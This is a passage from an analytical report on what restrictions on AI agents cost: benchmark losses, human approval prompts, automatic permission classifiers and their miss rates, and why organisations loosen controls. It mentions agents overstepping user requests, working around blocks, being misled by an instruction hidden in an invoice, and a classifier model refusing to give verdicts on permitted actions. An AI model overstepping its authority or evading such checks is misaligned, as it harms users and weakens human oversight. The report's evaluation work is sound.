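Tu and Tu then tested the model on 500 new tasks, with several attempts at each. The share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share that succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. The overall completion rate, which is the sum of the two, rose from 68.9% to 99.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from completing more tasks, and only about 4 points came from using less authority in tasks the model could already complete.

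The result also depended on the choice of training run. The researchers trained the model three times from different random starting points and used the best run for the main results. On a smaller test, the three runs had success rates without excess authority of 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%. That test came from the same 500 tasks, so picking the best run may have made the final figures somewhat too favourable.

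The trained behavior did not transfer well to other tests. On a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the model chose more powerful tools than it needed in 45.2% of scenarios before training and 45.0% after. The rate fell to 38.1% only after 400 more training steps, half of them on tasks styled after that benchmark. Adding an instruction to prefer narrow tools lowered it to 26.7%. The trained model's score on a general test of tool selection rose slightly, from 81.9% to 83.6%, so the training didn't seem to damage its other abilities.

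For the finance operator, such training might reduce false blocks without loosening any rule. But a trained agent can still misuse a permission it has. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes in place.

### How far do the results transfer?

A benchmark average applies to an operator's own work only if the mix of tasks is similar. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the loss ranged from 16 points in the office tasks to 46 in the bank tasks. If 80% of an agent's work resembled the bank tasks and 20% the office tasks, the expected loss would be:

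0.8 × 46 + 0.2 × 16 = 40 points

The finance agent spends much of its time acting on what suppliers write, so its loss under a system like FIDES could well exceed the benchmark's average of 30 points. It loses much less under the email rule because that rule restricts only who receives email.

AgentDojo tasks are also short. Most finish within five turns, whereas the finance agent makes about 20 calls per task. A longer task gives a policy more chances to block something, but may also give the agent more ways to work around a block, as it did in Toolathlon. We can't tell from AgentDojo which effect would be larger in the finance department.

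Newer models generally lose less, so the GPT-4o results probably overstate the loss from the same restriction today. GPT-4o lost most of its 30 points because it used variables clumsily, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with their strongest models. Better models help much less when the policy forbids the action the user wants. If the finance operator bans payments based on anything in a supplier's email, even a perfect model can't make such a payment unless somebody approves it.

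The researchers usually wrote the policies themselves and knew the benchmark well. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real operator doesn't know where attacks will come from, and if it marks more data as untrusted to be safe, it will block more legitimate work. It could also block less, for example by trusting emails from senders whose addresses it can verify.

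The smaller losses are hard to distinguish from chance. For a single run of 97 tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues give margins of error of 6 to 9 percentage points around each model's completion rate. Testing both versions of an agent on the same tasks gives a more precise comparison, but a difference of 5 tasks is still weak evidence. Even if the unrestricted agent completed 5 tasks that the restricted one failed, and their results matched on every other task, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time.

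All four models completed fewer AgentDojo tasks with Sapien, which suggests that the loss is real but small. The Toolathlon sample is less informative. If we treat the runs as independent, the difference between 43 and 45 successes in 80 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points, so it is compatible with no loss or with a loss several times as large as the finance agent's 3 points.

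## What does human approval cost, and what does it catch?

Human approval protects an operator only if the person answering notices when a request is dangerous. Much of the evidence on how people answer such requests comes from Anthropic's reporting on its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic also sells the automatic check it compares with human reviewers, so its figures need to be read alongside independent ones.

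### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code's manual mode. By August, the rate was 97%. These rates exclude people who have switched the prompts off. Anthropic suspects that many users click through without reading, but a high approval rate alone can't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

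The same users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a command, and it arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the gap between 39% and 3% probably overstates the difference in how carefully they review. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users pushed back against the agent's response at a similar rate, after about 46% of their prompts.

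Some approval prompts are hard to judge even when read carefully. Of the 290 user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. 70% of respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold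 for developers in general.

### What reviewers catch

To test human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

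The check missed only 6 of the commands that people stopped, so blocking every command that either a person or the check flagged would have stopped 943 commands, a rate 0.6 percentage points higher than with the check alone.

People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. But testers who click without reading may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the drop could be due to differences in who saw the later prompts.

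With a sample this large, chance could move the 13.6% by only about 2 points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger source of doubt. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and they were probably less careful than a developer protecting a live database. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were more obviously dangerous than many real mistakes. The study is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger among routine requests, but it doesn't show how often developers do so at work.

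People caught much more in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of those seven. The prompts were few and written in plain language, and more than a third were for out-of-bounds actions, which gave people a reason to stay alert. The same participants also falsely blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required.

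For a second group, a model allowed 8 of the actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 excessive ones. The protection failed at the human step, where participants approved 46% of the excessive actions.

Reviewers of finished code also seem to become more lenient with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Reviewing code is also a different task from answering permission prompts.

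People can miss a defect even when they actively check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained a silent defect. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, as severe as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automatic check. But people choose the mode to suit the work. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to verifying each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, according to Anthropic's account of its customers. If many users do the same, serious harm will be more common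 in manual sessions simply because the work is riskier.

### The time an approval takes

Deciding on a request is quick. In the simulated day, participants spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. When the model handled some of the actions, the number of prompts fell by 44%, but the total time fell by only 16%, to 120 seconds, presumably because the remaining decisions were harder.

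An interruption for approval can take up far more of a person's time than the decision itself. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which developers interrupted by something on their screens took 10 to 15 minutes to recover when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when doing architecture or security work.

Under the email rule, the finance staff approve 30 emails a month, which takes 4 minutes at 8 seconds each. If each request also broke someone's concentration for 10 minutes, that would add 5 hours. The staff could lose less time by answering requests in batches, but the agent would wait longer.

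Direct measurements of that wait are scarce. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses records of coding agents, measured the gap between an agent's response and the user's next request. The median was 1.4 minutes, and one gap in ten lasted more than 15 minutes. Waits at approval prompts may be shorter or longer. The project's records don't show when a person approved a call, so they provide only an upper limit on those waits.

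Supervision is also tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### How an automatic check replaces most prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check, and so do actions the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a separate classifier model, which judges whether the user authorised the action.

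The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from arguing to it for a bad action and keeps hostile text on a web page away from it. However, the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs, such as where the agent found the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the call before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the false-block rate was 8.5% with the first stage alone and 0.4% with both.

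The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. The full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Even so, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

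### How often does a session meet a false block?

Over a long session, even a rate of 0.4% adds up. If the classifier makes *k* independent checks on harmless calls, the chance of at least one false block is:

1 − (1 − 0.004)^*k*

For 200 checks, this is 55%.

Gusto found far fewer blocks in its own analysis, with about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 containing any block, right or wrong. The two figures are compatible if most sessions are short, since the formula gives 10% for about 26 checks. False blocks may also cluster, because a classifier that misjudges one of a company's tools may block it several times in one session and never in the others. Gusto's work and settings also differ from those of Anthropic's staff.

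The 10% figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones. It therefore can't show that the check is useful or that it doesn't slow legitimate tasks, though Anthropic presents it as evidence of both.

If the finance operator ran a similar check on all 20,000 of the agent's monthly calls, a false-block rate of 0.4% would mean about 80 false blocks. Spread at random over tasks of 20 calls each, they would affect about 77 of the 1,000 tasks. If every false block ended its task, the completion rate would fall from 90% to about 83%.

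### Letting the agent continue

A false block does less harm when the agent can keep working. In auto mode, the agent receives a reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way without evading the block. According to Anthropic, a false block then leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds an alternative. Repeated blocks are more disruptive in unattended work, because Claude Code ends the run when nobody is there to take over.

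OpenAI has comparable data for Codex, which runs most actions in a sandbox and needs approval to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that decides on these requests. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 ran in the sandbox.
- 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7.
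- After 4 of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route.
- After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Across the whole internal deployment, Codex sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

If the finance agent recovered from false blocks at the same four-in-seven rate, about 33 of its 77 affected tasks would still need a person. Seven denials are too few for a precise rate, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex recovers from more than half of all denials.

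OpenAI's reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% may not all be false blocks, because users may have been wrong to approve some of them. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, but testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

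### Independent tests of automatic checks

Outside researchers have measured much higher false-block rates on harder tasks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files it may delete.

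| Agent | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked in AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37% | 54% | 12% |
| Codex | 10% | 93% | 0.7% |
| Qwen Code | 31% | 80% | 13% |

The first two columns come from the vague tasks, and the last comes from banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Neither set of tasks is a sample of ordinary work, so the results don't refute Anthropic's 0.4%, but they suggest that an operator shouldn't assume the same rate for its own agent.

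Missing information caused most of the wrong approvals. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output. When the researchers stated the limits in each request, such as whose files the agent could delete, false blocks fell to 2–3% and wrong approvals fell to 8–26%.

The statements helped the agents too. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits spelled out, none attempted a forbidden action, and Claude Code correctly finished 94% of the tasks, up from 25%. An operator may therefore be able to reduce both risk and lost work by describing the agent's authority more clearly. The gain could be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's answer key, which left nothing out.

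When the researchers used a more powerful model, Claude Opus 5.5, for Claude Code's check, it refused to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so false blocks on the AgentDojo tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 permitted actions.

### Do people produce more without the prompts?

Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic. That follows almost directly from removing the prompts and doesn't measure useful work. The 25% lead in pull requests among business customers who use auto mode is closer to what an operator wants to know, but because people chose the mode themselves, it has two parts:

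observed gap = effect of auto mode on its users + gap that would exist anyway

Suppose users of auto mode ship 10 pull requests a month and other developers ship 8, a gap of 25%. That gap would be the same however many the first group would have shipped with manual prompts. If they would have shipped 10, auto mode has no effect, and if they would have shipped 9, it raises their output by 11%.

Some gap is likely anyway. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained 2%. They also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions showing that experienced users allowed automatic approval more often. Those users may well have shipped more code than others before auto mode existed.

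Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of useful work. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which pull requests written with AI were merged faster and received fewer reviews than purely human ones. Some of the time saved on approvals may therefore be spent later on fixing mistakes that nobody caught.

Anthropic could measure auto mode's effect on output by randomly choosing which accounts start in it and comparing the two groups, counting each account in its assigned group even if the user later switches modes. Auto mode could plausibly increase output, since some work is impractical with manual approval. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. Under manual approval, the agent would have stopped at the first prompt until the engineer responded.

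### Asking about groups of actions

An operator can also reduce approval prompts while leaving the decisions to people. MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues presented in December 2025, requests approval for groups of actions instead of single calls. It takes the groups from OAuth, a standard way for users to give one program limited access to their account on another. Each OAuth permission, or scope, covers a set of operations, such as everything needed to read a mailbox.

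The agent first submits a plan. MiniScope then looks for the narrowest set of scopes that would allow every call in it:

minimise the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*) over all scopes *v*

Here *x*(*v*) is 1 if MiniScope requests scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) depends on how many operations the scope allows. Suppose the finance agent has to read and answer an email. If a reading scope allows 30 operations, a sending scope allows 2 and full access allows 79, MiniScope would request the reading and sending scopes, at a total cost of 32.

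The user can grant a scope once, for the session or permanently, and the agent can then use every operation in it without asking again. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three months of simulated Gmail requests, with a language model playing the user. The simulated user answered only a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each operation. Across different types of simulated user, 18% to 60% of requests still needed confirmation. No real people took part, so the test can't show whether they would read the remaining prompts more carefully.

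Broader questions also give the reviewer less control. Someone who lets the finance agent send email has approved email to every address, so the operator still needs a separate rule about recipients. Without one, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make the agent email a fraudster without triggering an approval prompt.

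## Why do organisations loosen or bypass restrictions?

People usually work around security controls because the controls interfere with their work. Most of the evidence comes from studies of office staff, and many of those studies predate today's AI agents. They are still relevant because much of the burden of restricting an agent falls on people, who answer its requests for approval and redo the tasks it fails.

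### Effort that adds up

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the benefits and drawbacks they saw in complying, both for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues conclude that people will put only a limited amount of effort, their "compliance budget", into security, and that they comply less once the demands on them exceed it.

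A minor new rule can weaken existing ones because the effort of following them adds up. Suppose one finance clerk spends 5 hours a month handling all of the agent's requests to send email, and will tolerate about 6 hours of work from restrictions on the agent. A new rule that adds 2 hours brings the total to 7. The clerk may then start approving emails without reading them, even if the new rule has nothing to do with email. A test of the new rule on its own would miss this effect.

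A fixed limit in hours is a simplification, because the limit depends on how burdensome the work seems to the person doing it. Seventeen interviews can reveal such a pattern, but they are too few to measure how much effort people in general will tolerate.

### Shadow security

Employees who find a control unworkable often replace it with one of their own. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) call this shadow security in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*. They analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All 118 understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they actively protected it. Yet 53 said security had blocked their main task, and 47 said it had slowed them down.

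Their workarounds were often simple. Thirteen participants mentioned using a colleague's login, in one case because a new team member had waited about four months for access. Another participant got documents past the company's filter by asking senders to change the file extension. Someone who had no encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the file afterwards to protect the data, but Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such habits give a false sense of security.

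Managers often went along with the workarounds. In many teams the manager decided who had access to what, but the company judged both managers and staff on their productivity. The people who could loosen a control were therefore also affected by the delays it caused. The three managers in the study said they had received no security training.

The company's security staff rarely heard about any of this. Eight participants said nobody acted on the problems they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that a lack of complaints doesn't show that a control is working. If complaints about the finance agent's email rule become less frequent, the staff may have got used to the rule or found a way around it.

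The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The interviewers also didn't press them to admit breaking rules, so the counts may understate how common workarounds were. Kirlappos (2016) later extended the research in a doctoral thesis of the same name, which drew on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations. The thesis likewise concludes that employees adapt or replace official controls when they find the loss of productivity unacceptable. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies, also attributes the violations to conflict with productive work.

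### Can it be rational to ignore security advice?

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people are often right to ignore security advice. If the advice lowers someone's yearly chance of harm by Δ*p*, and the harm would cost *H*, the advice is worth following only if:

yearly cost of following the advice < Δ*p* × *H*

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim loses 10 hours cleaning up. Even advice that prevented every attack would save the average user only 6 minutes a year, or about one second a day. If following the advice takes longer than that, it wastes more time than it saves.

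Herley estimated that phishing, in which fake emails and websites trick people into giving up their passwords, cost Americans $60 million a year. That was 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online, or less than three minutes' work at the minimum wage. Banks also refunded most victims, so a customer who carefully checked every web address was mainly saving the bank's money. Browser warnings about a website's security certificate were even harder to justify, because legitimate sites regularly set them off and Herley knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

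The same test applies to an agent's approval prompts. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day at 8 seconds each spends about 26 hours a year on them, assuming 230 working days. If people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the prompts save time overall only if dangerous commands would otherwise take up more than about 190 hours of the developer's time a year. A developer who has never lost a day's work to an agent may reasonably doubt that the losses would be that large.

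Herley agrees that strong passwords are better than weak ones, but argues that the people who give security advice treat users' time as free. Herley compares them to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, because each adviser asks for a little effort and together they ask for more than anyone can give. If several departments each add a restriction to the same agent, they can exhaust its users' patience in the same way.

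*By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, draws on behavioural economics to describe employees who have limited time and knowledge. They settle for decisions that seem good enough, using rules of thumb and quick guesses about how risky or burdensome an action is. Herley tends to infer from people ignoring a rule that its burden outweighs its benefit. If the behavioural account is right, we can't make that inference, because someone who has clicked through hundreds of harmless prompts may be acting out of habit.

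Herley's calculation is also less suitable for deciding whether to remove an existing protection. It treats current losses as the most that advice could save, which is reasonable for new advice. But current losses may be low because the protection works. If the finance department has had no email fraud since the email rule began, it can't conclude that the rule prevents none. Also, an employee's mistake can harm the whole company, so the employee's own losses may be a small part of *H*.

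### How one complaint can undo a restriction

When a control wrongly blocks somebody, whoever fixes the problem can easily remove more protection than necessary. In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied cases from online forums and mailing lists in which administrators had to restore access that a system had wrongly denied. In 38.1% of the cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration by granting too much access. Many of these mistakes happened because administrators changed one setting after another until the access worked.

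People tend to ask for help with problems they can't easily solve, so the rate for routine fixes is probably lower. But the forums also spread bad fixes. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, describes a problem with the Apache web server where the most popular answer was to switch off the server's access control completely.

Xu and colleagues partly blame uninformative error messages. Shen (2022), in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis*, examined what five widely used server programs record when they refuse access. Under the default settings, 14% to 65% of the places in the code that can refuse a request recorded nothing, depending on the program. Many existing messages left out who had made the request or what it was for. In one case, a user couldn't download a file and the log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator tried several fixes,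 some of which gave other users access too.

In an experiment with 32 administrators and six real problems, the administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and only 1 with more detailed ones. The detailed messages also cut the time needed to find the cause by 64%, so the safer fixes didn't take longer.

An administrator who knows why access was denied can still choose too broad a fix. Shen, Shan and Zhou gave 20 professionals and graduate students five problems each. In one, a student volunteer couldn't open that year's applications to a university. Seven of the ten participants who worked without extra help made an insecure change, and four people added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, which could also read financial records. Across the five problems, a report that listed possible fixes and their side effects reduced the share of insecure fixes from 44%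 to 2%.

Shen and colleagues point out that users report access they lack but rarely notice access they shouldn't have. A fix that grants too much access can therefore stay in place until an attacker finds it.

Suppose a clerk complains that the finance agent can't email a new supplier who uses a free email service. The operator could add the supplier's address to the approved list, approve every address at that service, or delete the rule. Any of these would satisfy the clerk, but approving every address would let a fraudster receive the agent's emails by opening a free account, and deleting the rule would remove the protection altogether.

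The risk of making a fix that is too broad grows with each complaint, just as the risk of a false block grows over a long session. At the forum rate of 38.1%, the chance that at least one of five independent fixes is too broad would be 91%. Even if only one fix in ten were too broad, the chance would be 41%.

### How users loosen the rules on coding agents

A person using a coding agent can often remove a restriction with one click, just when it is most annoying, whereas an employee who wants to borrow a login has to find a willing colleague. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that let the agent run some or all shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad, with 5% of users allowing any command and another 43% allowing any program in a language such as Python. The share of users with such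 a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Allowing any Python program is almost the same as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. UpGuard (2026), a security company, explains how a user can end up with such a broad rule. After the user approves several similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule that allows them without further prompts. The rule has to cover small variations, so it may allow a command with any arguments. The user accepts the rule to finish the current task, but it stays in the settings afterwards.

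UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. In 22.2% of them, the agent could delete any file without asking, and in 19.7% it could send code to a shared repository. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that blocked anything.

Developers usually keep these files private, so those who published them may have been less careful than most. Only 14.5% of the files allowed any Python program, far below Anthropic's 43% for users with broad rules. This may be because each file covers a single project, while one user can have many. The files are also at least five months older than Anthropic's figures, and the two counts don't cover exactly the same set of languages.

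Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. It also reports that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines users who gave up very different amounts of protection, because someone who stops the agent from asking about one test command gives up much less than someone who turns off every check.

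We can't treat the 25% as a rate of bypass, because Anthropic's figures don't show whether users were switching off checks that an employer required. A developer working alone is responsible for the agent and may decide that the prompts aren't worth the trouble. Some of these sessions may also have run in a sandbox, where the agent could do little damage.

When a company lets individuals choose the settings, its real policy depends on their habits, and Wu and colleagues found that these differ widely. Two employees with the same written policy may therefore run the same agent with very different protection.

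### What organisations report

Surveys suggest that many organisations are under pressure to relax controls for AI. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* presents a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all of whom were using or testing AI. Delinea, which sells software that controls access to company systems, commissioned the survey from the research firm Censuswide. Ninety percent of respondents said their organisation pressured security teams to loosen access controls so that AI-driven automation would work, although only about 20% called the pressure strong.

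Delinea also asked what happens when security requirements conflict with business speed:

- Fewer than a third of respondents said their organisation consistently enforces the requirements.
- About a quarter said it grants exceptions case by case.
- Another quarter said it temporarily disables controls or grants permanent access.
- About 11% said people bypass the controls through unapproved tools.

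These answers describe what respondents think usually happens, so they don't measure how often any particular restriction fails. Delinea also benefits if companies worry about weak access controls. But the answers suggest that people with the authority to loosen restrictions do so more often than anyone bypasses them outright.

In the same survey, 73% of respondents agreed that giving AI agents and other software accounts permanent access increases risk, but 74% said it was necessary to keep systems running as expected. 68% said that security teams often accept it under operational pressure.

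*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a second survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The survey's sponsor appears to be Illumio, a security company whose executive Raghu Nandakumara comments on the results. Of the respondents, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Models had improved over that year, and some organisations may have added other checks, so the drop in approvals doesn't by itself show carelessness. More worryingly, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before the right safeguards were in place.

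Nandakumara explains that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful one. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". These companies have no restriction to loosen, because staff come to depend on the agent's broad access before anyone tries to limit it.

Employees may also turn to a different agent. In Delinea's survey, 53% of respondents said they regularly found unapproved AI tools or agents using company systems or data. This looks like a modern form of shadow security, but the survey doesn't show that restrictions caused it. Some employees may have wanted a tool the company didn't provide.

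The finance operator would find such a switch hard to detect. If a clerk copied supplier emails into a personal agent to avoid the email rule, the official agent would receive fewer tasks and its flip count would fall. The operator might conclude that the rule was causing less trouble, when the clerk had moved the work to an agent with no such rule.

### Quiet abandonment and justified loosening

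Removing a mistaken restriction can be the right decision. But when an organisation quietly abandons a restriction, people lose its protection without a responsible person having weighed that loss against the work the restriction was preventing.

Suppose the finance operator deletes the email rule. It might do so on a busy Friday because two clerks have complained, intending to restore the rule on Monday. Or it might first find that the rule makes 30 tasks a month fail, compare that loss with the risk of fraud, and have the head of finance approve the removal. The agent gains the same permissions either way, but the company only knows what risk it has taken on, and who accepted it, in the second case.

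Delinea's categories don't clearly separate reasoned decisions to loosen a control from abandonment of it. A case-by-case exception may be a careful decision, or a manager may approve every request without reading it. A temporary suspension may be reasonable in an emergency but becomes abandonment if nobody ends it. Gerald Auger, a security practitioner quoted by Delinea, says suspended controls "will never be re-enabled". That is one person's experience, and the survey didn't measure how many were restored.

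It is hard to find detailed public accounts of a company tightening an agent's permissions and later relaxing them. Companies have little reason to publish them, especially if the reversal followed complaints. The closest cases involve companies that replaced one control with another. At Gusto, according to Anthropic, fatigue from constant prompts was pushing engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely, so the company adopted auto mode. Gusto had to compare the automatic check with the likely alternative, which was engineers not checking at all.

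Anthropic loosened a default in Claude Code and published its reasons. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans used auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Anthropic also published its test results, gave administrators of business accounts more time to review the change, and still recommended manual review for risky changes to live systems. It designed auto mode's classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address.

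Auto mode also ignores any saved rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The new default was therefore stricter than the old settings for a user who had allowed every Python program. But the rule remains in the settings file and applies again when the user leaves auto mode.

Some of Anthropic's evidence is weak, as the comparison of pull requests showed, but outsiders can dispute its reasons because it published them. They can't do this for a permission that a developer saved months ago to stop a prompt from appearing, because no reasons were published.

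### When one team pays and another benefits

Quiet abandonment is more likely when the people who bear the cost of a restriction get little of its benefit. Let *C* be the yearly cost of a rule to the team that works under it, and let *s* be the share of the avoided loss that this team would otherwise have borne. If nobody else pays for the rule, the company gains by keeping it when *C* < Δ*p* × *H*. But the team is better off without it when *C* > *s* × Δ*p* × *H*. The two conflict when:

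*s* × Δ*p* × *H* < *C* < Δ*p* × *H*

In the finance example, staff lose 5 hours a month to approvals and interruptions. If they also spend 20 minutes redoing each of the 30 failed tasks, the total is 15 hours a month, or $7,200 a year at $40 an hour. If the rule lowers the yearly chance of a $200,000 fraud from 10% to 2%, the expected saving is 0.08 × $200,000 = $16,000 a year, so the company should keep the rule. But if only a tenth of a fraud loss would come out of the finance department's budget, the department's expected saving is $1,600 a year, which is less than the $7,200 it pays in staff time.

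Even careful finance staff could want the rule gone, because it inconveniences them every week, whereas most years would pass without a fraud even if there were no rule. If their manager can approve exceptions, as managers could at the company Kirlappos and colleagues studied, the department can remove the rule by exempting one supplier at a time.

Security teams have the opposite incentive. They would take much of the blame for a fraud, but they don't have to redo the agent's failed tasks. They may therefore defend a rule that costs the company $30,000 a year to save $16,000. Staff who bypass that rule save the company money. But they do it quietly, so the security team never learns that the rule was bad and may impose it on the next agent.

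## When is a restriction worth its cost, and how can it be kept in force?

A restriction is worth keeping if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its capability cost. The expected loss from an incident is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. One rule may guard against several kinds of incident, such as fraud and accidental leaks, so the test adds them together:

keep the restriction if *C* < sum of Δ*p*(*i*) × *H*(*i*) over all kinds of incident *i*

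*C* is now the monthly capability cost and Δ*p* is the drop in an incident's monthly probability. *H* is still the damage the incident would do.

### Pricing the email rule

In the finance example, the email rule makes 30 tasks a month fail, sends 30 to a person for approval and makes the agent do 90 another way. The operator has to put a price on each of these effects to compare them with the damage from a fraud.

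| Effect | Tasks a month | Price of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task fails | 30 | $40 | $1,200 |
| Person approves an email | 30 | $2 | $60 |
| Agent takes another route | 90 | $0.50 | $45 |
| Total | 150 | | $1,305 |

The $40 for a failed task covers the staff time to redo it and an allowance for late payments. An approval costs $2 for three minutes of a clerk's time, and a detour costs 50 cents for extra computing and delay. These prices are invented, but failed tasks make up 92% of the total, so the operator should take the most care over pricing them. If each approval broke a clerk's concentration for ten minutes and cost $7, the total would rise only to $1,455.

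Assume that a fraud through the agent's email would cost the company $200,000, and that the rule cuts its monthly probability from 2% to 0.5%. The expected loss the rule prevents each month is:

(0.02 − 0.005) × $200,000 = $3,000

The company therefore gains $1,695 a month on average by keeping the rule. The rule breaks even if a fraud would cost $1,305 / 0.015 = $87,000, and loses money if a fraud would cost less.

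The operator can also assume the damage is $200,000 and solve for the break-even reduction in risk. The rule then has to lower the monthly risk by 0.65 percentage points, or prevent about one fraud every 13 years. People may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate a monthly probability.

### A narrow exception

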